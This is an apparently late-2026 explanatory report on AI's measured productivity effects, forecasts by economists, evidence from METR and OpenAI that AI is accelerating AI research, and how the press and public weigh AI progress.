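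The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%. Outside economists predicted a 39% cut, and outside machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterward, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers in general, because these developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects were unusually demanding. One participant, Domenic, worked on an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript. The gap between what participants felt and what METR measured is likely to matter for longer than the slowdown itself, because many claims about AI's effect on productivity come from asking users how much time they saved.

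METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original group now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

METR (2026) calls these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants ran several AI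 agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The slowdown measured in early 2025 therefore no longer describes current tools, but nobody has a reliable measurement to replace it.

### Invention, products, adoption, reorganisation

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that diffusion takes decades, large gains for individuals could have little effect on the economy for a long time. They argue that each step from invention to widespread use has its own speed limit. The limit on the first step, inventing methods such as large language models, matters least to their argument.

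Second, companies turn methods into products. A model that usually works is not yet reliable enough for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Developers of driverless cars also improved their systems through repeated trials, but this took more than two decades because each trial could hurt someone. Office software is less dangerous, but much of an organisation's knowledge exists only in its employees' heads, so developers can't train a model on it.

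Third, people have to adopt the products, which means changing their habits and learning where the tool fails. Caution slows this in high-stakes fields, often with good reason. For example, a tool that the health-software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied on a clue that would come too late to be useful.

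The last step is reorganisation, when firms rebuild their work around the technology, and laws and customs change with it. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. Language models led to AI code editors, which let individuals make simple apps for themselves. The final step would be software tailored closely to each person.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric factory, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly 40 years electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners simply replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when owners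 gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order that production required instead of around the shafts. They also had to give workers more autonomy, change how they hired and trained them, and learn by experiment how to run such a factory.

Critics reject the comparison. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that a technology can spread gradually and still be fundamentally unlike earlier ones. A version of the essay on the forum LessWrong compares AI to search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread within years, and objects that surveys of adults miss much of the use by businesses. These are fair points about how fast people start using AI, but they are less useful for judging its effect on productivity, because smartphones spread in the years after 2007, when American productivity grew by only 1.5% a year.

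A stronger reply is that AI may speed up its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, document how the firm works and answer employees' questions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker", which a company could take on much like a new employee. He expected the economic effects to arrive suddenly as a result, because firms would still be struggling to install weaker systems when one that needed little installation became available.

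That would weaken the limits on building products and changing office routines, but it would do less about legal liability, safety trials or knowledge that nobody has written down. It also requires agents reliable enough to work with little supervision, and agents still fail at many research tasks, even inside the leading laboratories.

### What economists forecast

Economists' forecasts differ by more than a factor of ten, mainly because they disagree about how many tasks AI will take on. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, published one of the lowest in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each:

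- AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and firms would find it profitable in about 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks.
- On these tasks AI would cut labour costs by about 27%, or total costs by about 14.4%, since labour is only part of the cost.
- The total gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66% over ten years.

This is a gain in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of both labour and capital. Acemoglu considered it an upper limit because the early experiments had tested AI on relatively easy tasks. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), but chose other figures from the research. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, so they expected about as large a gain in one year as Acemoglu did in ten.

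Acemoglu's ten-year estimate for the share of tasks already looks low next to Todd's figure of 5.7% for the end of 2025, less than two years into that period. The comparison is rough, because using AI for a task doesn't necessarily save money, and the METR trial shows how easily people can misjudge whether it does.

Goldman Sachs made the best-known forecast of any bank. In 2023 its economists estimated that AI could raise American labour productivity growth by nearly 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years once its use was widespread, or about 16% in total. Later that year they said they expected a measurable effect on American output to begin in 2027, so the weak results so far don't contradict their forecast.

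| Forecaster and year | Forecast | When people could judge it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | At most 0.66% more total factor productivity over ten years | 2034, or earlier if gains are much larger | Too small to detect in yearly figures |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | About 0.68 points a year for ten years | Around 2030, if growth stays high or falls back | Growth above the 2007–2019 rate, cause unclear |
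| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Nearly 1.5 points a year for ten years after wide adoption | From 2027 for the first effects, late 2030s for the total | About 20% of firms use AI |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years | Mid-2030 | No general job losses, some sign of reduced hiring of the young |
| Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics, 2026 | 50,000 new jobs a month in early 2027, because of higher interest rates and AI | July 2027 | Average of 70,000 a month in 2026 |

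Amodei's warning is the furthest from current conditions, since he also said that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%, and it is now 4%. His forecast runs until 2030, but Fairlie and Wu note that Altman has already said he expected more displacement by now. Tombs's forecast can be checked first, but even if it is right, it will be weak evidence about AI because he also names interest rates as a cause.

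### Slow technology, or early stage of a fast one?

A small effect today is consistent with a slow technology, but also with a fast one that started recently. Suppose AI raises output by 0.1% in its first year. If the gain grows by another 0.1 points each year, it reaches 0.3% in the third year and 0.7% in the seventh. If it doubles each year, it reaches 0.4% in the third year and 6.4% in the seventh. No one could detect the 0.1-point difference in the third year, because the BLS revises its statistics by more than that. Hanania is right that the large effects haven't arrived, which is evidence against predictions that they would come by 2026 but only weak evidence against predictions that they will come in 2029.

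The history of earlier technologies doesn't settle the matter either, because their productivity gains took years to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to SIEPR, measurable returns came in the late 1990s, after firms had bought suitable software, retrained staff and reorganised. That delay lasted more than ten years, about half as long as with electricity, and ChatGPT is only four years old.

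The two explanations predict different things about the industries that use AI most, such as software and finance. If AI is a fast technology, output per hour in those industries should grow faster than in the rest of the economy, and the gap should widen more each year. If reorganisation limits the pace, the gap should grow slowly even if the models keep improving quickly. Goldman's finding about technology-related sectors is an early hint of such a gap, but economists would need several years of data to separate it from the effects of earlier investment. The employment gap for young workers has widened fairly steadily, by about four points in 11 months, which doesn't look explosive.

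New companies offer an earlier test because they have no old way of working to replace. A firm that started in 2026 can organise its work around AI agents from the start, just as a new factory in the 1920s could be designed around electric motors. If such firms can serve as many customers as established rivals with a small fraction of the staff, and quickly take business from them, the economy could change before older organisations adapt. If they need nearly as many people, or stay confined to software, the decades-long transition that Narayanan and Kapoor expect becomes much more likely.

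## Is AI speeding up its own development, and how does each side read the evidence?

The companies that make AI have gone furthest in rebuilding their work around it. If AI helps them build better AI, which then helps them even more, electrification is a poor guide to the pace of change, because electric motors didn't help design their successors. The strength of this feedback loop also determines how long a government can safely wait for clearer evidence.

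Suppose a dangerous capability is four years away at the old pace of progress. If AI's help doubles the pace for one year and the pace then returns to its old level, the capability arrives after three years. If the pace stays doubled, it arrives after two. If the pace doubles again after the first year, it arrives after 18 months. These three cases look identical during the first year, so even a reliable measurement of a doubled pace would leave much of the dispute unresolved.

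### METR inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 after 11 weeks of access to the company. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, internal surveys and records of spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length.

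This judgement is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a rate at which one year brings nearly as much progress as two did earlier. The interval does not include all the uncertainty, because the result also depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

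Unreleased models make a large difference to the evidence. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models that outsiders cannot test.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. That share is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 if the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, or about 0.3 of the extra 0.4 if it is only 1.4 times. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration.

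AI mostly helps by assisting human researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that, in METR's view, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. An earlier METR experiment also found little ability to do research independently. Six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already heavily optimised. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, each with a budget of up to $10,000. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spent $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so they would have achieved about 4% with the same money. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the task had few easy improvements left.

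Anthropic's staff describe a much larger effect than METR does. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and faster individuals do not speed up the whole company by the same amount, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

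The second reason can account for a large gap. Suppose AI does half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The project then takes 0.5 ÷ 12 + 0.5, or about 0.54, of its original time, so it finishes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would finish only twice as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) makes the same point about research, where hard-to-automate tasks take up a growing share of the work as everything else gets quicker.

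In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* had proposed a stricter definition for such claims. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic valued its AI as much as having every technical employee work four hours for every hour they work now, in meetings as well as in coding. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had reached this level. By this definition, a twelvefold gain would be extraordinary.

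### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said a full account could help rivals go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

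Readers can therefore examine the 1.9 figure and the objections to it, but they have to take much of the argument about its cause on trust. There is some reason to trust METR, which is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress could attract investors.

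Exaggeration for investors does not explain everything, however. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

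METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within a year, such as a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms, and saw no evidence of a major obstacle. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis, which would help most in judging whether a doubled pace will last.

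### Catching up, spending more, or getting help from AI

Months before METR's report, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered other explanations for Mythos's strong results. The results might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after falling behind its rivals. Anthropic might also have trained an unusually large model, which would bring later progress forward without making future progress faster. Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large.

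The later evidence weakens two of these explanations. METR's measurements include several newer models, so a single lucky result cannot explain them, and METR rules out faster growth in training compute. It remains plausible that Anthropic was catching up. METR accepts that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included fits this explanation.

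In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR, because training compute is only one input. A company can also hire more researchers, buy better data and pay for more experiments. Naam adds that their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI.

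The two explanations also overlap. If a company spends ten times as much on AI agents and its research speeds up, an economist can attribute the gain to spending and METR can attribute it to AI. The distinction matters for forecasts. Acceleration that depends on rising budgets should fade, because a company cannot multiply its budget every year. But if each new model gives researchers more help per dollar, the acceleration can continue after spending levels off.

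### OpenAI's smaller acceleration

OpenAI published its second report on research acceleration on 18 November. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, far from a doubling. The comparison is loose because the two periods overlap and the figures cover different sets of models. Still, OpenAI's smaller acceleration is what one would expect if part of Anthropic's came from catching up.

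OpenAI's use of agents has grown much faster than its index. In May, the average researcher's agents did about half of an eight-hour workday's work per day, and by October they did 5.7 workdays' worth. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and those in the top tenth each used at least $23,000. Most of the period covered by the index came before this increase, and research done in October will mainly affect later models, so the 17% gain doesn't measure what an elevenfold increase in agents' work produces.

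OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In a separate question, the median answer was 30% of the team's computing power, so keeping the agents is worth as much as multiplying the remaining computing power by about 1.4. These are rough estimates based on opinions about an imaginary trade, but both are far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

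Agents at least doubled their success rates on research tasks between March and October, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Success rates can rise without a better model if researchers learn to avoid hopeless requests, and they can fall if researchers give agents harder work.

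People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Colleagues working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

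AI may therefore not speed up the half of the project that depends on judgement. OpenAI's researchers complained that agents lack "research taste", and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists planning experiments among their weaknesses. In METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues found a similar weakness on tasks without a clear right answer. One OpenAI researcher believed he was better than AI at choosing ideas but had no confidence that this would remain true for long.

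### Hours at 50%, minutes at 80%

How much progress an AI system appears to show can depend on the success rate required of it. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of four hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first figure was a record, while the second was about the same as for older models, so a reader could take the release as evidence of rapid progress or of almost none.

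In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar and asks for results at 95% or 99%. If the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length, Claude Opus 4.5's two results imply a 95% horizon of about two minutes.

Whether a high success threshold is appropriate depends on how much work a failure causes. When software can check the answer immediately, researchers can run several agents and keep whichever result works. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. But failures are often not independent. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks of about two hours, so repetition would not have helped there. When a person has to read the work closely to find the mistake, a 50% success rate may save no time.

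OpenAI's figures show how much the choice of threshold affects the apparent rate of progress. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations that use the same constant-factor rule and assume the two groups of tasks take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| OpenAI's agents on real research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% | 2-fold |
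| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7-fold |
| Implied 50% time horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% time horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, while the horizon at 80% barely changed. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. But the pattern supports Naam's claim that agents have improved at long tasks much faster than they have become dependable.

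Naam's own estimate for OpenAI is also 16 minutes at 80% success, and his estimate for Google is nine minutes. His OpenAI figure matches the table exactly partly by luck, because he raised it to allow for researchers giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. This adjustment favours AI, and he says other reasonable choices would not change his conclusions much.

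The forecasts in Naam's comparison deserve more scrutiny. He finds that they exceed real performance by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google, which implies forecast horizons of about nine and six hours. These horizons come from the models' scores on the Epoch index rather than from METR measurements, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The longest METR measurement he cites is four hours, for Mythos Preview in early 2026. Replacing the forecast horizons with that figure shrinks the gaps to 15 and 27, although newer models would probably have scored higher than Mythos Preview.

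If experts finish METR's tasks ten times as fast as its testers do, the largest difference Naam mentions, agents are only three to four times worse on real work than the forecasts imply. At 14 index points a year and five points per doubling, horizons double about every four months, so agents would close that gap in seven to nine months. Naam would object that progress on real work is too slow for this. The OpenAI data support him at 80% success but not at 50%.

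His evidence also concerns a different kind of help than METR found at Anthropic. An agent can save a researcher hours by nearly finishing a job, even if it needs a correction and so doesn't count as an independent success. Horizons of a few minutes are therefore compatible with a large gain from assistance, but much harder to reconcile with AI running research by itself in the near future.

### Who changed their mind

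Zvi writes that METR's report moved many people towards earlier dates, but that he changed his own only slightly because he had already made his major updates. He thinks a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement, with AI doing the research without people, less than a year away. He also places the acceleration several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Naam finds that the same scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can handle by more than a factor of 100. Zvi is looking at how fast one company's models improve, while Naam is looking at what agents can finish reliably without help.

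Zvi assumes that warnings from company insiders are broadly sincere and well informed, and that a trend will continue unless someone can identify what will stop it. For him, the missing evidence probably strengthens the case, since METR suggests that it published only the arguments it was allowed to make. A reader who starts from the companies' financial interests will give the missing evidence much less weight.

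The people who changed their views most seem to be those who had expected little acceleration. By Zvi's account, METR's team was among them, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Their expectations were reasonable, because improvements in AI normally get harder to find. However, most of METR's evidence comes from one company, and OpenAI's 17% falls within Greenblatt's range.

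Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described herself as a reader of the report, said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. She was judging the current pace and gave no new date. Todd extended Anthropic's internal data on how much research its models lead, and projected that they would be leading it by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. His method assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which is doubtful if they mostly require judgement. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had already moved their dates slightly earlier during 2026.

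Naam, by contrast, thinks the new data from OpenAI and Google should make people doubt forecasts of imminent superintelligence, though he accepts that AI may have sped up Anthropic's research. He assumes that the best guide to future progress is how dependably AI works unsupervised. He also discounts evidence that outsiders can't inspect, and calls Anthropic's refusal to publish its evidence irresponsible. Marcus had set a similar test in May, before any of these reports appeared. He credited much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checkers, and expected the same techniques to work less well on tasks that can't be checked this way. METR claims only to have found a doubled pace on well-specified tasks, which on Marcus's assumption is weak evidence about general intelligence. For their argument, Zvi and Todd need to assume only that AI research consists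 largely of tasks that can be specified and checked.

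## Do the press, the public and financial markets give AI too little weight?

METR published its report on Anthropic two days after the American midterm elections, in what Mother Jones calls a "midterms-dominated news cycle". People who expect transformative AI soon see this as typical of how little attention newspapers, voters and investors give to what they consider the biggest story of their lifetimes. Their critics say that newspapers cover AI constantly and print whatever AI companies tell them.

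Giving AI "too little weight" could mean paying it too little attention, underestimating the chance of large effects, or worrying about the wrong effects. These mistakes don't always occur together, since someone who reads about chatbots every day may still find superintelligence absurd. Polls and article counts measure attention. To judge whether people's expectations are too low, researchers need forecasts they can compare with outcomes, or prices that depend on what investors expect. Whether people worry about the wrong effects is harder to judge because they disagree about which effects matter most, but researchers can at least record which subjects and sources journalists choose.

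### What the public has heard and what it expects

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025, 95% had heard or read at least a little about AI, including 47% who had heard a lot. At the end of that year, only about 0.6% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the most important national problem. This doesn't show that the public gave AI too little weight, because the question asks for one problem facing the country now, and someone who expects AGI in 2030 could sensibly answer "prices".

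The public expects less from AI than experts do. In the first three surveys of the LEAP panel, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. The median expert expected Americans to use generative AI for 18% of their work hours in 2030, while the public expected 10%. Experts expected driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips that year, compared with the public's 12%. Experts gave a 63% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity or the car by 2040, and the public gave 43%.

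A forecast lower than the experts' is mistaken only if the outcome turns out closer to what the experts predicted. That happened in mathematics, where about 23% of experts and 6% of the public thought AI would master the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030, and it had nearly done so by September 2026. The outcomes for cars and work hours are not yet known. LEAP's public sample is also unusual because many of its 1,400 members had taken part in earlier research, though the organisers weighted their answers to match the population.

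The public seems to underestimate what AI systems can do, but it expects more harm from them than experts do. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and found that 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. 17% of the public thought AI would be good for the country over that period, compared with 56% of the experts. If the experts are right about jobs, the public gives job losses too much weight.

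### Why growth surprises people

People are bad at extrapolating accelerating growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers. One series was a pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five successive years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index should be about 22,000. In tasks like this, two-thirds of participants often gave answers below a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

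The same mistake would make AI's progress look slower than it is. Suppose AI can complete half-hour tasks in January and one-hour tasks in May. Someone who expects the length to grow by another half-hour every four months would predict two-and-a-half-hour tasks by the following May. If the length keeps doubling every four months, it will reach eight hours by then.

The tendency to underestimate exponential growth can explain why people without training in forecasting expect too little, but it doesn't explain the specialists' errors well. Todd and Cotra, for example, knew that AI's time horizon was growing exponentially but misjudged how fast. The bias also doesn't show that a trend will continue. Wagenaar and Sagaria decided in advance how the series in their experiments would continue, but AI's trend could change.

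### The comparison with February 2020

The most widely read version of this complaint is *Something big is happening in AI*, by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer (2026). Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, puts its readership at more than 70 million. Shumer wrote that in February 2020 anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric, and that within about three weeks the whole world had changed. He thought AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

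Shumer's main evidence was his own work. He would describe an app to an AI system, leave for four hours and come back to finished software that was usually perfect. He argued that most people had not noticed the change because they had tried AI in 2023 or were using free versions, which he said were more than a year behind the paid ones.

Parts of the comparison are sound. A quantity that keeps doubling looks unimportant until shortly before it is very large, and people near the source see it first. In March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans tended to imagine coronavirus cases rising by a constant amount, and that correcting this mistake increased support for social distancing. Shumer's point about free versions also plausibly explains why someone's impression of AI might be out of date.

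The speeds are very different, though. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows a thousandfold in a month. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, so a thousandfold increase would take more than three years. Shumer himself wrote about the next two to five years and conceded that disruption would take time to work through the economy.

AI also spreads differently from Covid. Pavón objects that Covid was "indifferent to human institutions", while AI has to get through markets, regulation, procurement and legal liability. A hospital, for example, has to decide to buy an AI system. This objection applies best to effects that depend on customers. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, whose victims don't buy anything, and for research inside AI companies, which can adopt their own tools immediately.

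Shumer wrote that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it near perfectly in six months. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours in the seven months to October 2026, but they still failed more than half the time. Shumer's account of his own productivity may also be unreliable. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and Shumer runs a company that sells AI writing tools.

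In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agree that AI completes complex tasks at record speed, but call Shumer's tone and his other conclusions irresponsible. His practical advice was milder, and following it doesn't require believing that AI resembles a pandemic. He told readers to spend an hour a day experimenting with AI, build up savings and be careful about debts that assume their present income.

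The comparison with February 2020 also assumes part of its conclusion, because that month is memorable for the fact that people who worried about Covid were right. It shows that sensible people can dismiss a real danger, but not how often alarms that seem overblown really are.

### Whose word do journalists take?

Some prominent journalists made Shumer's argument a year before he did. In March 2025 Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* said on his podcast that people from AI laboratories and government kept coming to him to say that AGI was about to arrive, meaning systems that could do nearly anything a person can do at a computer, only better. They had once expected it in five to 15 years and now expected it in two or three. Klein thought they were right, and that the country was unprepared partly because nobody knew what preparing would involve.

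His colleague Kevin Roose published a similar column ten days later. Roose expected at least one company to claim it had built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. He argued that most institutions were unprepared even for the AI that already existed, and he thought people who dismissed AGI as a fantasy were giving the public a false sense of security.

Neither forecast has reached its deadline. Klein's runs until March 2028 and is harder to meet, because the systems have to exist. A company could fulfil Roose's just by issuing a press release, so its coming true would be poor evidence that AGI had arrived. Their complaint about preparation doesn't depend on either date.

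Klein relied heavily on what insiders told him, and an essay in Prospect in October 2026 attacks this habit. It describes the uproar after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, the presenter answered only "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton called this estimate "not unreasonable".

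Neither Coxon's warning nor Hubinger's was new. Nick Bostrom had published a book on the danger in 2014, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published a more alarming one in 2025. News coverage of a danger can therefore surge without new evidence, so the amount of coverage is a bad measure of whether people take AI seriously enough.

One view is that the press gives AI plenty of attention but focuses on the wrong questions. The linguist Emily Bender complains in *Prospect* that journalists treat people in the industry with "wide-eyed credulity", whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that rules designed for a "future fantasy" would distract governments from the power AI companies already have. The essay lists harms that don't require superintelligence,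 including misinformation, the use of other people's work without permission, energy-hungry data centres and lost jobs.

Bender's complaint gives journalists a good reason to ask what insiders know and what they stand to gain, but it doesn't show that the insiders are wrong. Independent critics make mistakes too. The *Prospect* essay states that AI's real successes come from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The following month, a mathematician used Claude, a general-purpose model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

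Some reporters question insiders closely. A Mother Jones article on METR's findings points out that METR depends on Anthropic for access, that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that one of the report's authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. The article also calls the warning of a disaster within six months an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover.

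### What studies of news coverage found

Several research teams have analysed large samples of articles to see what press coverage of AI is typically like. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nearly 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

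Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Sunny Tsai and Su Yeon Cho (2019) studied AI coverage in five major American newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Business and technology were the main topics, and articles mentioned AI's benefits more often than its risks, though they described the risks in more detail. A much larger study by Lu Xian and colleagues used software to rate the tone of 24,827 articles published around the world between January 2018 and November 2023. Most were neutral or positive. Business coverage was the most favourable, while articles on regulation and security were neutral or negative.

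Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins (2023) sorted 671 British headlines about AI from the first five months of 2023 by theme and found that impending danger was the most common. ChatGPT had become popular shortly before. The articles may have been calmer than their headlines, which editors write to attract readers.

These studies support Bender's claim that companies set much of the agenda, at least in 2018. They don't show whether journalists exaggerated what AI could do, because an article about a product launch can be accurate. They also predate the events of 2026, and none compares the tone of coverage with how fast AI was improving at the time. They provide almost no evidence on whether the press has underestimated AI.

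### A sceptic in a prominent place

Leading magazines have published sceptics. In August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5 to disappointed reviews, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in the *New Yorker* what would happen if AI didn't get much better. He argued that making models bigger had stopped producing leaps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Companies had turned to refining models after their main training, but he doubted this would produce comparable gains. He expected steady but gradual progress that would greatly change programming and academic life but probably leave most of the job market intact.

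This was a poor forecast of what AI could do. The longest 50% time horizon grew about fivefold in the next six months, and the mathematical results followed within the year. Newport's expectation about jobs has been roughly right so far, since the evidence shows little displacement beyond reduced hiring of young people in some occupations. Shumer was largely right about the technology but wrong about the economy of 2026.

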